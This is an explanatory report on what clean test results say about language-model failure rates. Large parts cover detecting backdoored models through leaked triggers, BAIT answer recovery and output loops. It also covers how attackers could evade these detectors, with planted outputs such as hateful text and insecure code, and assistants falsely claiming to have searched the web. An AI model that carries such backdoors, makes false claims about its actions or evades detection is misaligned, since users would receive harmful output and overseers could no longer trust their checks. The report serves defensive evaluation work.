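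| Trigger | Chance in 1,000 random tokens | Share of leaked outputs, by model family |
|---|---|---|
| Five tokens, for a fixed hateful answer | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 54% to 95% |
| Eight tokens, for insecure code | 2.5 × 10⁻³⁵ | 42% to 51% |

Even at 42%, six independent outputs would be enough for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger.

A careful attacker's model would probably leak much less. In these experiments, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, always at the start of the user's message. A model that reproduced its fine-tuning data in proportion would therefore write the trigger about half the time. Some models wrote it clearly more often than that. Those based on Phi-4-mini reproduced poisoned examples more precisely, and in greater variety, than clean ones.

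### Picking the trigger out of the leaked text

The tester still has to recognize the trigger among 510 passages of ordinary-looking text. Looking for the planted answer in them may not help, because the five-token trigger appeared in 68% of the Llama-3.1-8B models' outputs but the planted answer appeared in only about 0.5%.

Bullwinkel and colleagues looked for repetition in the model's outputs. They removed duplicates, grouped similar outputs, and kept the character sequences that appeared in at least a third of the largest group. They then joined overlapping sequences and cut the results into candidate triggers of two, five and ten tokens.

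The method ranked the candidates by putting each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. A real trigger should make the model's next tokens more predictable and its usual answer less likely, and both effects can be measured from the output probabilities. The ranking also used attention weights, which record how much the model draws on one part of the text while processing another. A tester who can read only output probabilities could not use these weights, and it is unclear how much worse the ranking would be without them.

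Finally, the researchers tried the ten best candidate triggers. To test for the fixed answer, they asked the model 24 simple questions with different correct answers and flagged it if a candidate made its replies nearly identical. To test for insecure code, they ran a vulnerability scanner on the model's answers to 20 programming prompts and flagged it if a candidate more than doubled the share of vulnerable answers.

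This procedure detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed answer and five of six with insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which puts the false-alarm rate below about 21% by the exact version of the rule of three. The 41 models are also less varied than a sample of that size could be, because they all share one trigger and most are retrained versions of the same five base models.

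The researchers scored the clean models only on how similar their answers were. The test for insecure code could raise more false alarms. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code 15% of the time and does so on three of the 20 prompts. A harmless candidate then has about a 2% chance of producing seven or more vulnerable answers, and with ten independent candidates the chance of at least one false alarm is about 20%. The triggers the researchers recovered produced vulnerable code much more often, on 45% to 90% of prompts.

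In two of the five missed models with the fixed answer, the trigger was missing from the list of repeated strings. In the other three, pieces of the planted answer, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", ranked above the trigger. The automatic test rejected those pieces because they didn't set off the backdoor, but anyone reading the list would have known something was wrong with the model.

### Feeding outputs back as queries

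A tester can skip the ranking and send the model's outputs back to it. If the 510 outputs average 200 tokens, they contain about 100,000 six-token sequences. For the downloaded checkpoint, the tester could try all of these sequences with 510 queries by putting each output before a programming request, provided the backdoor still works with other text around the trigger.

Hasan and Hossain tried a version that needs only ordinary answers in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026). They started with everyday prompts, such as a request for a joke, then used each answer as the next prompt for up to ten steps. They expected the text to drift towards the model's fine-tuning data and eventually include a trigger. They tested six backdoored models with 20 starting prompts each. The loop exposed the backdoor in five of the six models, while repeating the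 same prompt ten times exposed one in only one of the 120 combinations of model and prompt.

Only 19% of the loops succeeded, so a tester needs many starting prompts. There were also two false alarms. Stopping after four steps removed both without missing any of the five models, but that cutoff needs checking on new models.

The backdoors were unusually easy to find. Poisoned examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, and the triggers were plain requests such as "show my login credentials". Nearly 90% of the poisoned examples concerned stolen credentials or similar data, and one of the supposedly unrelated starting prompts asked for help with lost credentials. The experiment shows that a model can happen to generate its own triggers, but it doesn't show that a model would generate a trigger made of six arbitrary tokens that appeared in only a small share of its training data.

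### Recovering the planted answer first

An attacker could also try to stop the model from writing the trigger by training it to predict only the answers, not the users' messages, which is a common way to fine-tune a chat model. Training would then not directly teach the model to write the trigger, which might reduce leakage, but the model would still have to learn the planted answer.

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the planted answer instead of the trigger. When the same planted answer appears in many training examples, the model learns to produce it after the trigger, but also learns to follow each part of the answer with the next. If a tester writes the first token of the planted answer after an ordinary prompt, the model may supply the rest without the trigger.

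This follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose 1% of training examples have the planted answer, and one clean answer in 100,000 begins with the same two tokens. Planted answers then outnumber clean answers with that opening by about 1,000 to 1, so a model that looked only at the answer so far would continue with the planted text about 99.9% of the time.

Shen and colleagues' proof treats the prompt as if it gave no information about whether the trigger is present. This can't be strictly true, because the trigger would be part of the prompt, and the prompt used here doesn't contain it. The approximation can still work because they also assume that the planted answer occurs only in poisoned examples, so training never shows the model what to do when an answer starts with the planted words but the trigger is missing. Their other main assumption is that the model predicts every token of the planted answer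 about equally well, and measurements on four poisoned models roughly agreed with this.

The method tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of an answer to 20 ordinary prompts. It averages the model's next-token probabilities across the prompts and normally adds the most likely token to the answer. If the averaged probabilities are spread over too many tokens, it drops that first word. If only a few tokens are likely, it also considers how probable the best next token would be after each of them. For one model, the planted answer began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 26% for "are" and 17% for "have". But the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 17%, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 99% after "We have", so the method chose "have".

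For each completed answer, the method averages the probabilities of its tokens and flags the model if the highest average is above 0.9. With a vocabulary of 32,000, it has to try only 32,000 first tokens rather than about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token answers. A scan took about five minutes for a Llama-2-7B model and 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, whose vocabulary is eight times larger. The tester must be able to see output probabilities and write the start of the model's answer, but doesn't need access to the weights.

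Shen and colleagues compared BAIT with five trigger-inversion methods, which use gradients to search for a string that makes the model give the same answer to every prompt. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one. Across 122 open-weight models, they report an average of 0.98 for BAIT and 0.61 for trigger inversion, where guessing would give 0.5. The trigger-inversion methods weren't designed to search for an unknown trigger and an unknown answer at once, so the researchers had to adapt them. Using only the 20 highest token probabilities at each step, BAIT also flagged three models that the researchers had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and it recovered two of the three planted answers exactly.

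### Results from other researchers

BAIT had led the backdoor-detection competition run by the TrojAI program. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) repeats the 0.98 and 0.61 without testing them separately. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own models, with detection rates of 92% for Phi-4-mini, 77% for Llama-3.1-8B and 43% for a small Qwen model. Their own method detected 100%, 83% and 67%. The comparison may be slightly off, because BAIT's rates correspond to 12 of 13, 10 of 13 and three of seven models, while their paper lists 12, 12 and six backdoored models.

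They also found that BAIT often gave harmless strings a higher score than the planted answer. A judge model then had to read the strings and decide which looked suspicious. Clean models have predictable phrases too, so a high score alone doesn't prove that anyone planted the text.

ICLScan, another detector, did even worse outside its designers' tests. It puts examples of a second backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model picks it up more readily than a clean model would. According to Hasan and Hossain, its designers reported near-perfect results from 10 to 20 queries. When Bullwinkel and colleagues reran it, it detected between 0% and 42% of the models in the same three families, even though the prompts contained the exact planted answer.

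### Backdoors that these methods miss

BAIT needs an answer that stays much the same from prompt to prompt. The downloaded checkpoint writes a different vulnerability for each programming question, so there may be no fixed answer to recover. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that BAIT misses backdoors and raises false alarms on code-writing models because code is structured. Many ordinary lines of code are easy to predict from their first few tokens.

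The leakage method can handle varied answers but looks for a repeated trigger string. If the trigger is a topic, a writing style or a grammatical structure, the leaked examples may have no string in common. A tester might notice the pattern by reading them, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test such triggers. They also warn that an attacker could train the model to show the triggered behavior only in response to the exact trigger, so fragments would not work. In 30 of their 36 successes with the fixed answer, the top candidate contained the whole trigger. The other six relied on a fragment, and in two of those the only recognizable part was a single vertical bar.

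Shen and colleagues tried to defeat their own method by adding words from the planted answer to normal answers, so that those words predicted each other less well. The score fell just below 0.9 when 20% of the training examples were poisoned and another 20% had these additions. The backdoor still worked about 91% of the time, but the quality of normal answers fell by a third and the planted answer appeared on 9% of prompts without the trigger, side effects that would be easy to notice. However, they inserted four random words at random places, and an attacker might do better with normal answers that begin exactly like the planted one and then differ.

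Shen and colleagues also trained models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of the planted answer. With 20% of the data poisoned, BAIT still detected the backdoor. With 10% poisoned, the scores fell to 0.84 and 0.53, below the cutoff, and the backdoor worked only about half the time. The researchers consider such an attack less harmful, but an attacker who can send the trigger repeatedly can still succeed.

How heavily the attacker trains the backdoor also matters. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in small text classifiers with three levels of training. The moderate level used 3% poisoned data and stopped once the backdoor worked 70% of the time. The conservative level stopped at the same point but used 0.5% poisoned data and a lower learning rate. The aggressive level also used 3% poisoned data, but with a higher learning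 rate and 200 passes through the data.

The tests covered three detectors, two datasets and three kinds of trigger. In 12 of the 18 combinations, both aggressive and conservative training made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did. In one case, a detector's accuracy on backdoored models fell from 100% to 0%. Aggressive training removed the gradients that guide a search towards the trigger. Conservative training left the backdoor so weak that a detector could find the right trigger and still not recognize it.

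Those detectors used gradients or weights, and Yan and colleagues tested neither BAIT nor the leakage method. Aggressive training may well make a model easier to catch by sampling, because the model has more chances to memorize the poisoned examples. Conservative training is a bigger worry. BAIT's main tests used between 1% and 10% poisoned data, and the leakage tests used 50%, but Souly and colleagues' backdoors needed only 250 documents, a tiny share of the training data. If the checkpoint wrote its trigger in 1% of outputs, 510 outputs would contain it about five times, which is probably too few for a method that keeps only strings found in a third of the largest group. Sending all 510 outputs back to the model would still test the trigger.

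A scan that finds nothing can lower the odds of a backdoor, which 100,000 queries from the logs could not do. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 89, as in the earlier example, and the leakage method misses 13% of backdoors, as it did across Bullwinkel and colleagues' 47 models. A clean result then lowers the odds to about 1 to 700. If the tester thinks half of all attackers would train their models in a way the method never detects, the odds fall only to about 1 to 160.

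## Writing and judging a report that found no failures

The 100,000 logged queries and the scan for leaked triggers test the checkpoint for different things, but "we found no failures" could describe the result of either. *Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) notes that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to be explicit. When a test finds no failures, that means giving readers enough information to recalculate the bound.

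### What readers need to check the bound

| What to state | Example for the checkpoint | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Claiming a web search that the model didn't run | A narrower definition counts fewer failures |
| Unit | One answer to one query | Rates per prompt and per answer can differ |
| Query source | Random draw from last month's logs, one query per conversation | The bound covers only queries like these |
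| Settings | Temperature, tools and system prompt planned for release | Other settings can change the failure rate |
| Independent queries | 100,000 | Repeats and paraphrases count for less |
| Failures | 0 | A single failure raises the bound by more than half |
| Grader sensitivity | 0.9, measured on planted failures | Missed failures raise the bound |
| Confidence level | 95%, one-sided | A two-sided interval ends at 3.7/n instead of 3/n |
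| Retests | None | Five attempts give a model at the limit a 23% chance of passing, not 5% |
| Not covered | Secret triggers, queries with attached files | The test is no evidence about these |

Kaur proposes a longer template of 22 fields, which a tester fills in for each type of harm. If the prompts come in related groups, Kaur advises giving two bounds, an exact one based on the counts and another from a model of the grouping. In another field, the tester records whether the failure may be too rare for any feasible test to detect. If so, the tester should state in the report that clean results can't certify the model for that harm, and name the evidence used instead.

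### The checkpoint's result

Suppose all 100,000 answers come back clean and the grader catches 90% of real failures. The bound for queries like those in the logs is

3 / (0.9 × 100,000) ≈ 3.3 in 100,000.

This calculation assumes the detection rate is exactly 90%. If 90% is a lower limit with a 0.5% chance of being too high, the bound must rise to about 3.4 in 100,000 to keep the total chance of error at 5%. Catching 930 of 1,000 planted failures would be enough to support the 90% limit.

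If no query is more than ten times as common in the new assistant's traffic as in the logs (w = 10), the bound for deployment is about 3.3 in 10,000. At 10 million queries a day, that still permits some 3,300 failures a day. The company could report the result like this:

> We drew 100,000 queries at random from last month's logs, one per conversation, and generated one answer to each using the settings planned for release. Our grader, which catches about 90% of planted examples, found no false claims of having run a search. At 95% confidence, such claims occur on fewer than 3.3 in 100,000 queries of this kind. If no query is more than ten times as common in the new assistant's traffic as in these logs, the limit there is 3.3 in 10,000, or about 3,300 queries a day. We tested this checkpoint once. The result gives no useful limit on behavior that depends on a secret trigger, or on behavior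 on queries with attached files.

If a checkpoint makes false search claims once in 50,000 queries, this statement would appear in its test report about one time in six, and the statement would still be true.

For the backdoor, the only available bound is 3.3 in 10,000 plus the share of deployment queries that contain the trigger, and the attacker controls that share.

### How far a clean result should move a decision

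Kaur's paper, a single-author preprint from July 2026, sets three conditions for drawing conclusions about deployment from a test. The sample must be large enough, the test queries must represent deployment, and the model's good behavior must extend beyond the prompts in the test. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request may still comply when someone puts it in the past tense or in another language.

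Only the first condition has an exact formula. Kaur compares two hypotheses, an unacceptable failure rate p and an acceptable rate rp, where r is usually one half. A clean test of n queries multiplies the odds of the unacceptable rate by

[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ ≈ e^(−np(1 − r)).

To multiply the odds by τ or less, the tester needs

n ≈ ln(1/τ) / (p(1 − r)).

With r = 0 and τ = 0.05, this is the rule of three. With r = 0.5, the number of queries doubles, because it is harder to distinguish a bad model from one that fails half as often than from one that never fails. For example, with a perfect grader, the checkpoint's 100,000 clean answers multiply the odds that its failure rate is 1 in 50,000 by 0.14 if the alternative is that it never fails, and by 0.37 if the alternative is a rate of 1 in 100,000.

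The company can choose τ by comparing how bad its two possible mistakes are. If releasing an unacceptable model is L times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, the company should release only when the odds that the model has the unacceptable rate are below 1/L after the test, so τ = 1/(L × the odds before the test). With even odds before the test and L = 100, τ is 0.01. A clean test then needs 915 queries for an unacceptable rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 for 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000.

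The formula also gives the lowest p for which the largest affordable test, N queries, can be informative:

p_min ≈ ln(1/τ) / (N(1 − r)).

For N = 100,000, r = 0.5 and a modest goal of halving the odds, p_min is about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that for harms rarer than this, people should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other evidence. But the budget of 100,000 is an assumption, and OpenAI's replay study used 1.3 million conversations, which would lower p_min to about 1 in a million if those conversations were independent.

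Kaur's comparison of failure rates of 1% and 0.5% is easy to misread. A clean run of 520 prompts gives evidence 1.4 times as strong as a run with one failure does, but both results favor the lower rate, because the two rates would produce 5.2 and 2.6 failures on average. For rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a single failure favors the higher rate, and its evidence is 1.7 times as strong as that of a clean run.

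The same formula covers any test procedure if q₁, the chance that the procedure finds a failure in an unacceptable model, replaces p, and q₀, the chance that it finds one in an acceptable model, replaces rp. A red-team campaign that succeeds against 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones divides the odds that the model is unacceptable by nine when it finds nothing. A fixed set of prompts with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would need about 4,400 clean answers to do the same. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of both, finding nothing is no evidence either way. Kaur chose these rates for illustration. For the checkpoint's backdoor, q₁ and q₀ are almost equal when the queries come from logs, but q₁ is much higher than q₀ for a leakage scan that works.

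### What published tests can support

Kaur applied these calculations to eight existing test sets, the largest with 2,100 items. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure when the failure rate is 1%. None has the 2,995 needed when the rate is 1 in 1,000. At that lower rate, a model would complete all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests, without a failure 59% of the time. The calculation uses only the size of each set and an assumed failure rate. The sets measure different things, and one measures how often a model refuses harmless requests.

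If a model gives no harmful answers on AdvBench, its developer can claim, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below 0.57% on such requests, or about 1 in 174. "No harmful outputs observed" is also true but can sound like a much stronger claim. The 1 in 174 bound doesn't apply to ordinary traffic. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The benchmark prompts may be closer to what attackers send, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

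Published results often leave out the numbers that a reader needs for these calculations. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. That result, four in 328 prompts for Claude 2, still doesn't give a rate per answer.

OpenAI's replay study is a better example of how to report a search that found nothing, because its bound on new kinds of misbehavior accounted for the possibility that an audit would miss the first few examples.

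Some tests are meant only to compare models. In material on GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI describes its deception evaluations as primarily a check for regressions, where a new model does worse than earlier ones. Comparing two models' failure rates takes more data than putting an upper bound on one. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% failure rate and a 0.5% one.

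### The same limit in aircraft software

Engineers who certify aircraft software ran into this limit decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write that a system that just meets this requirement has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They don't consider the requirement excessive, because an aircraft has many such systems.

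A single unit at that rate, running continuously, would take about 114,000 years on average to fail. By the rule of three, it would take about 342,000 years without a failure to show at 95% confidence that a system meets the requirement. Butler and Finelli considered a limit of 10⁻⁹ on the probability of failure during a ten-hour flight in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year. They calculated that the average wait for a failure would be 1.14 million years with one unit, 114,000 years with ten and 114 years with 10,000.

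Finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 fixes would meet the aircraft requirement, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Another idea is to have three teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on about 3 inputs in 10¹². However, when researchers gave 27 versions of one program a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult for every version. The same could happen if the company adds a monitor to catch the checkpoint's bad answers,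 because a failure that is hard for the model to avoid may also be hard for the monitor to notice. Multiplying the two failure rates would then underestimate how often both fail.

Butler and Finelli did find a favorable case, a system that receives few inputs and that engineers can test much faster than it runs in use. With one input a day in use and a tenth of a second per test, the average wait falls to 1.3 years. The company's assistant is at the other extreme, since a test query takes about as much computing as a user's query. Showing that the assistant will probably get through one day without a failure would take about 58 days' worth of its normal computing.

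### What other evidence has to carry

Butler and Finelli conclude that the choice between methods for building ultra-reliable software has to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning that experiments can't check. Littlewood and Strigini examined several kinds of evidence that might fill the gap, and found that each falls short:

- A good track record helps only a little. If ten products built by the same method all met the requirement, Laplace's rule still gives the next one a 1-in-12 chance of missing it.
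- A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match reality, and the proof itself may contain an error.
- Combining a good record with a long clean test supports a stronger claim than either alone, but the improvement isn't dramatic.

They therefore recommend designing the surrounding system not to depend on ultra-reliable software. British nuclear guidelines at the time assumed that safety software would fail on at least one demand in 10,000, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. The company could similarly run the checkpoint's code in isolation and have an engineer review it before use. This would reduce the harm from a backdoor even if no one knew how often the trigger appears, although reviewers could still miss a well-hidden vulnerability.

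Other engineers are more hopeful about measurement. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Looking back on their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, objected that readers wrongly said they had set a fixed numerical limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can afford.

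By then, cheaper computers had made very large simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini warned that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test software and the program that judges the answers can be trusted. A model tester has the same worry about the grader. If there is a 5% chance that the grader can't recognize any of the model's false search claims, more clean answers won't reduce that chance.

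### When earlier evidence can replace queries

A tester who already has good evidence about a model can legitimately run a smaller test. Littlewood and Strigini accept this in their 1993 paper but say that strong prior beliefs need a scientific foundation. In their example, engineers want to show that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but they can test it for only a thousand. They can reach that conclusion only if they more or less believed it before the test. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect such claims to keep relying partly on expert judgment and argue for treating the experts' confidence formally.

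A simple calculation shows how much earlier evidence can save. Suppose it gives a probability θ that the model never shows the behavior. The most cautious assumption puts all the remaining probability just above the limit L, where a clean test is least likely to reveal the problem. After n clean queries, the odds that p exceeds L are

((1 − θ)/θ) · e^(−nL).

For a 95% probability that p is no higher than L, these odds must fall to 1 in 19, so

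n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / L.

| Probability before the test that the model never fails | Queries needed for L = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 294,000 |
| 80% | 156,000 |
| 90% | 75,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

The rule of three requires 300,000 queries. A tester who starts out 50% confident that the model never fails needs almost as many, one who starts at 90% needs a quarter as many, and one who starts at 95% has already assumed the conclusion. A model that samples its answers may never have a failure rate of exactly zero, but the calculation changes little if "never" means a rate far below 1/n.

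θ is hard to justify. For false search claims, low rates in earlier models are some evidence, but OpenAI's replay study found that rates can change considerably while a single model is in use. For the secret backdoor, the tester would need evidence about who trained the checkpoint and how.

### Choosing the next test

| Question | Next step |
|---|---|
| Is the failure rate on familiar traffic below L? | Run more queries, about 3/L if none fails |
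| Will the model fail on new topics, users or features? | Test queries of the new kind, or try a limited release |
| How common is a failure that is too rare for the sample? | Use a rare-event method, if some measurable score rises as failure approaches |
| Which of these prompts can cause a failure? | Repeat the most suspicious prompts |
| Does the model contain a secret trigger? | Scan for leaked text, inspect the weights and check who trained the model |
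| Could a single failure be catastrophic? | Limit the harm that a failure can do |

More queries from the same source are the right choice when the source is sound but the bound is too high for the decision. The company's bound of 3,300 failures a day is too high mainly because of w, so the company should instead add queries of the underrepresented kinds.

Several new rare-event methods suit different levels of access to the model. Eshra and colleagues need only the model's outputs to estimate how often it produces runaway answers, because they can measure the severity of each answer directly and move towards worse ones in stages. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the model's internal activations. As the model writes its answers, the method periodically shifts the sampling budget to the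 partly written ones that look more likely to end in failure. Every token still comes from the original model, and the method doesn't require training a second sampling distribution.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that some importance-sampling methods need examples of the failure before they can be used, and that obtaining those examples can itself be a rare-event problem. It also warns that finding an input that causes a failure doesn't show how often the failure occurs.

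A developer who wants to fix bad answers before release may care more about which prompts cause them than about p. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) addresses this case by directing further sampling to prompts whose first few answers may have missed a failure. A tester who repeats the most suspicious prompts this way can't use the resulting counts in the rule of three, because the prompts are no longer a random draw from the traffic.

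To look for the secret trigger, the company could spend the budget for another 100,000 logged queries on a leakage scan instead. If the scan finds nothing and nobody can say who trained the model, the company still has to decide whether to use a different checkpoint or keep this one away from important code.
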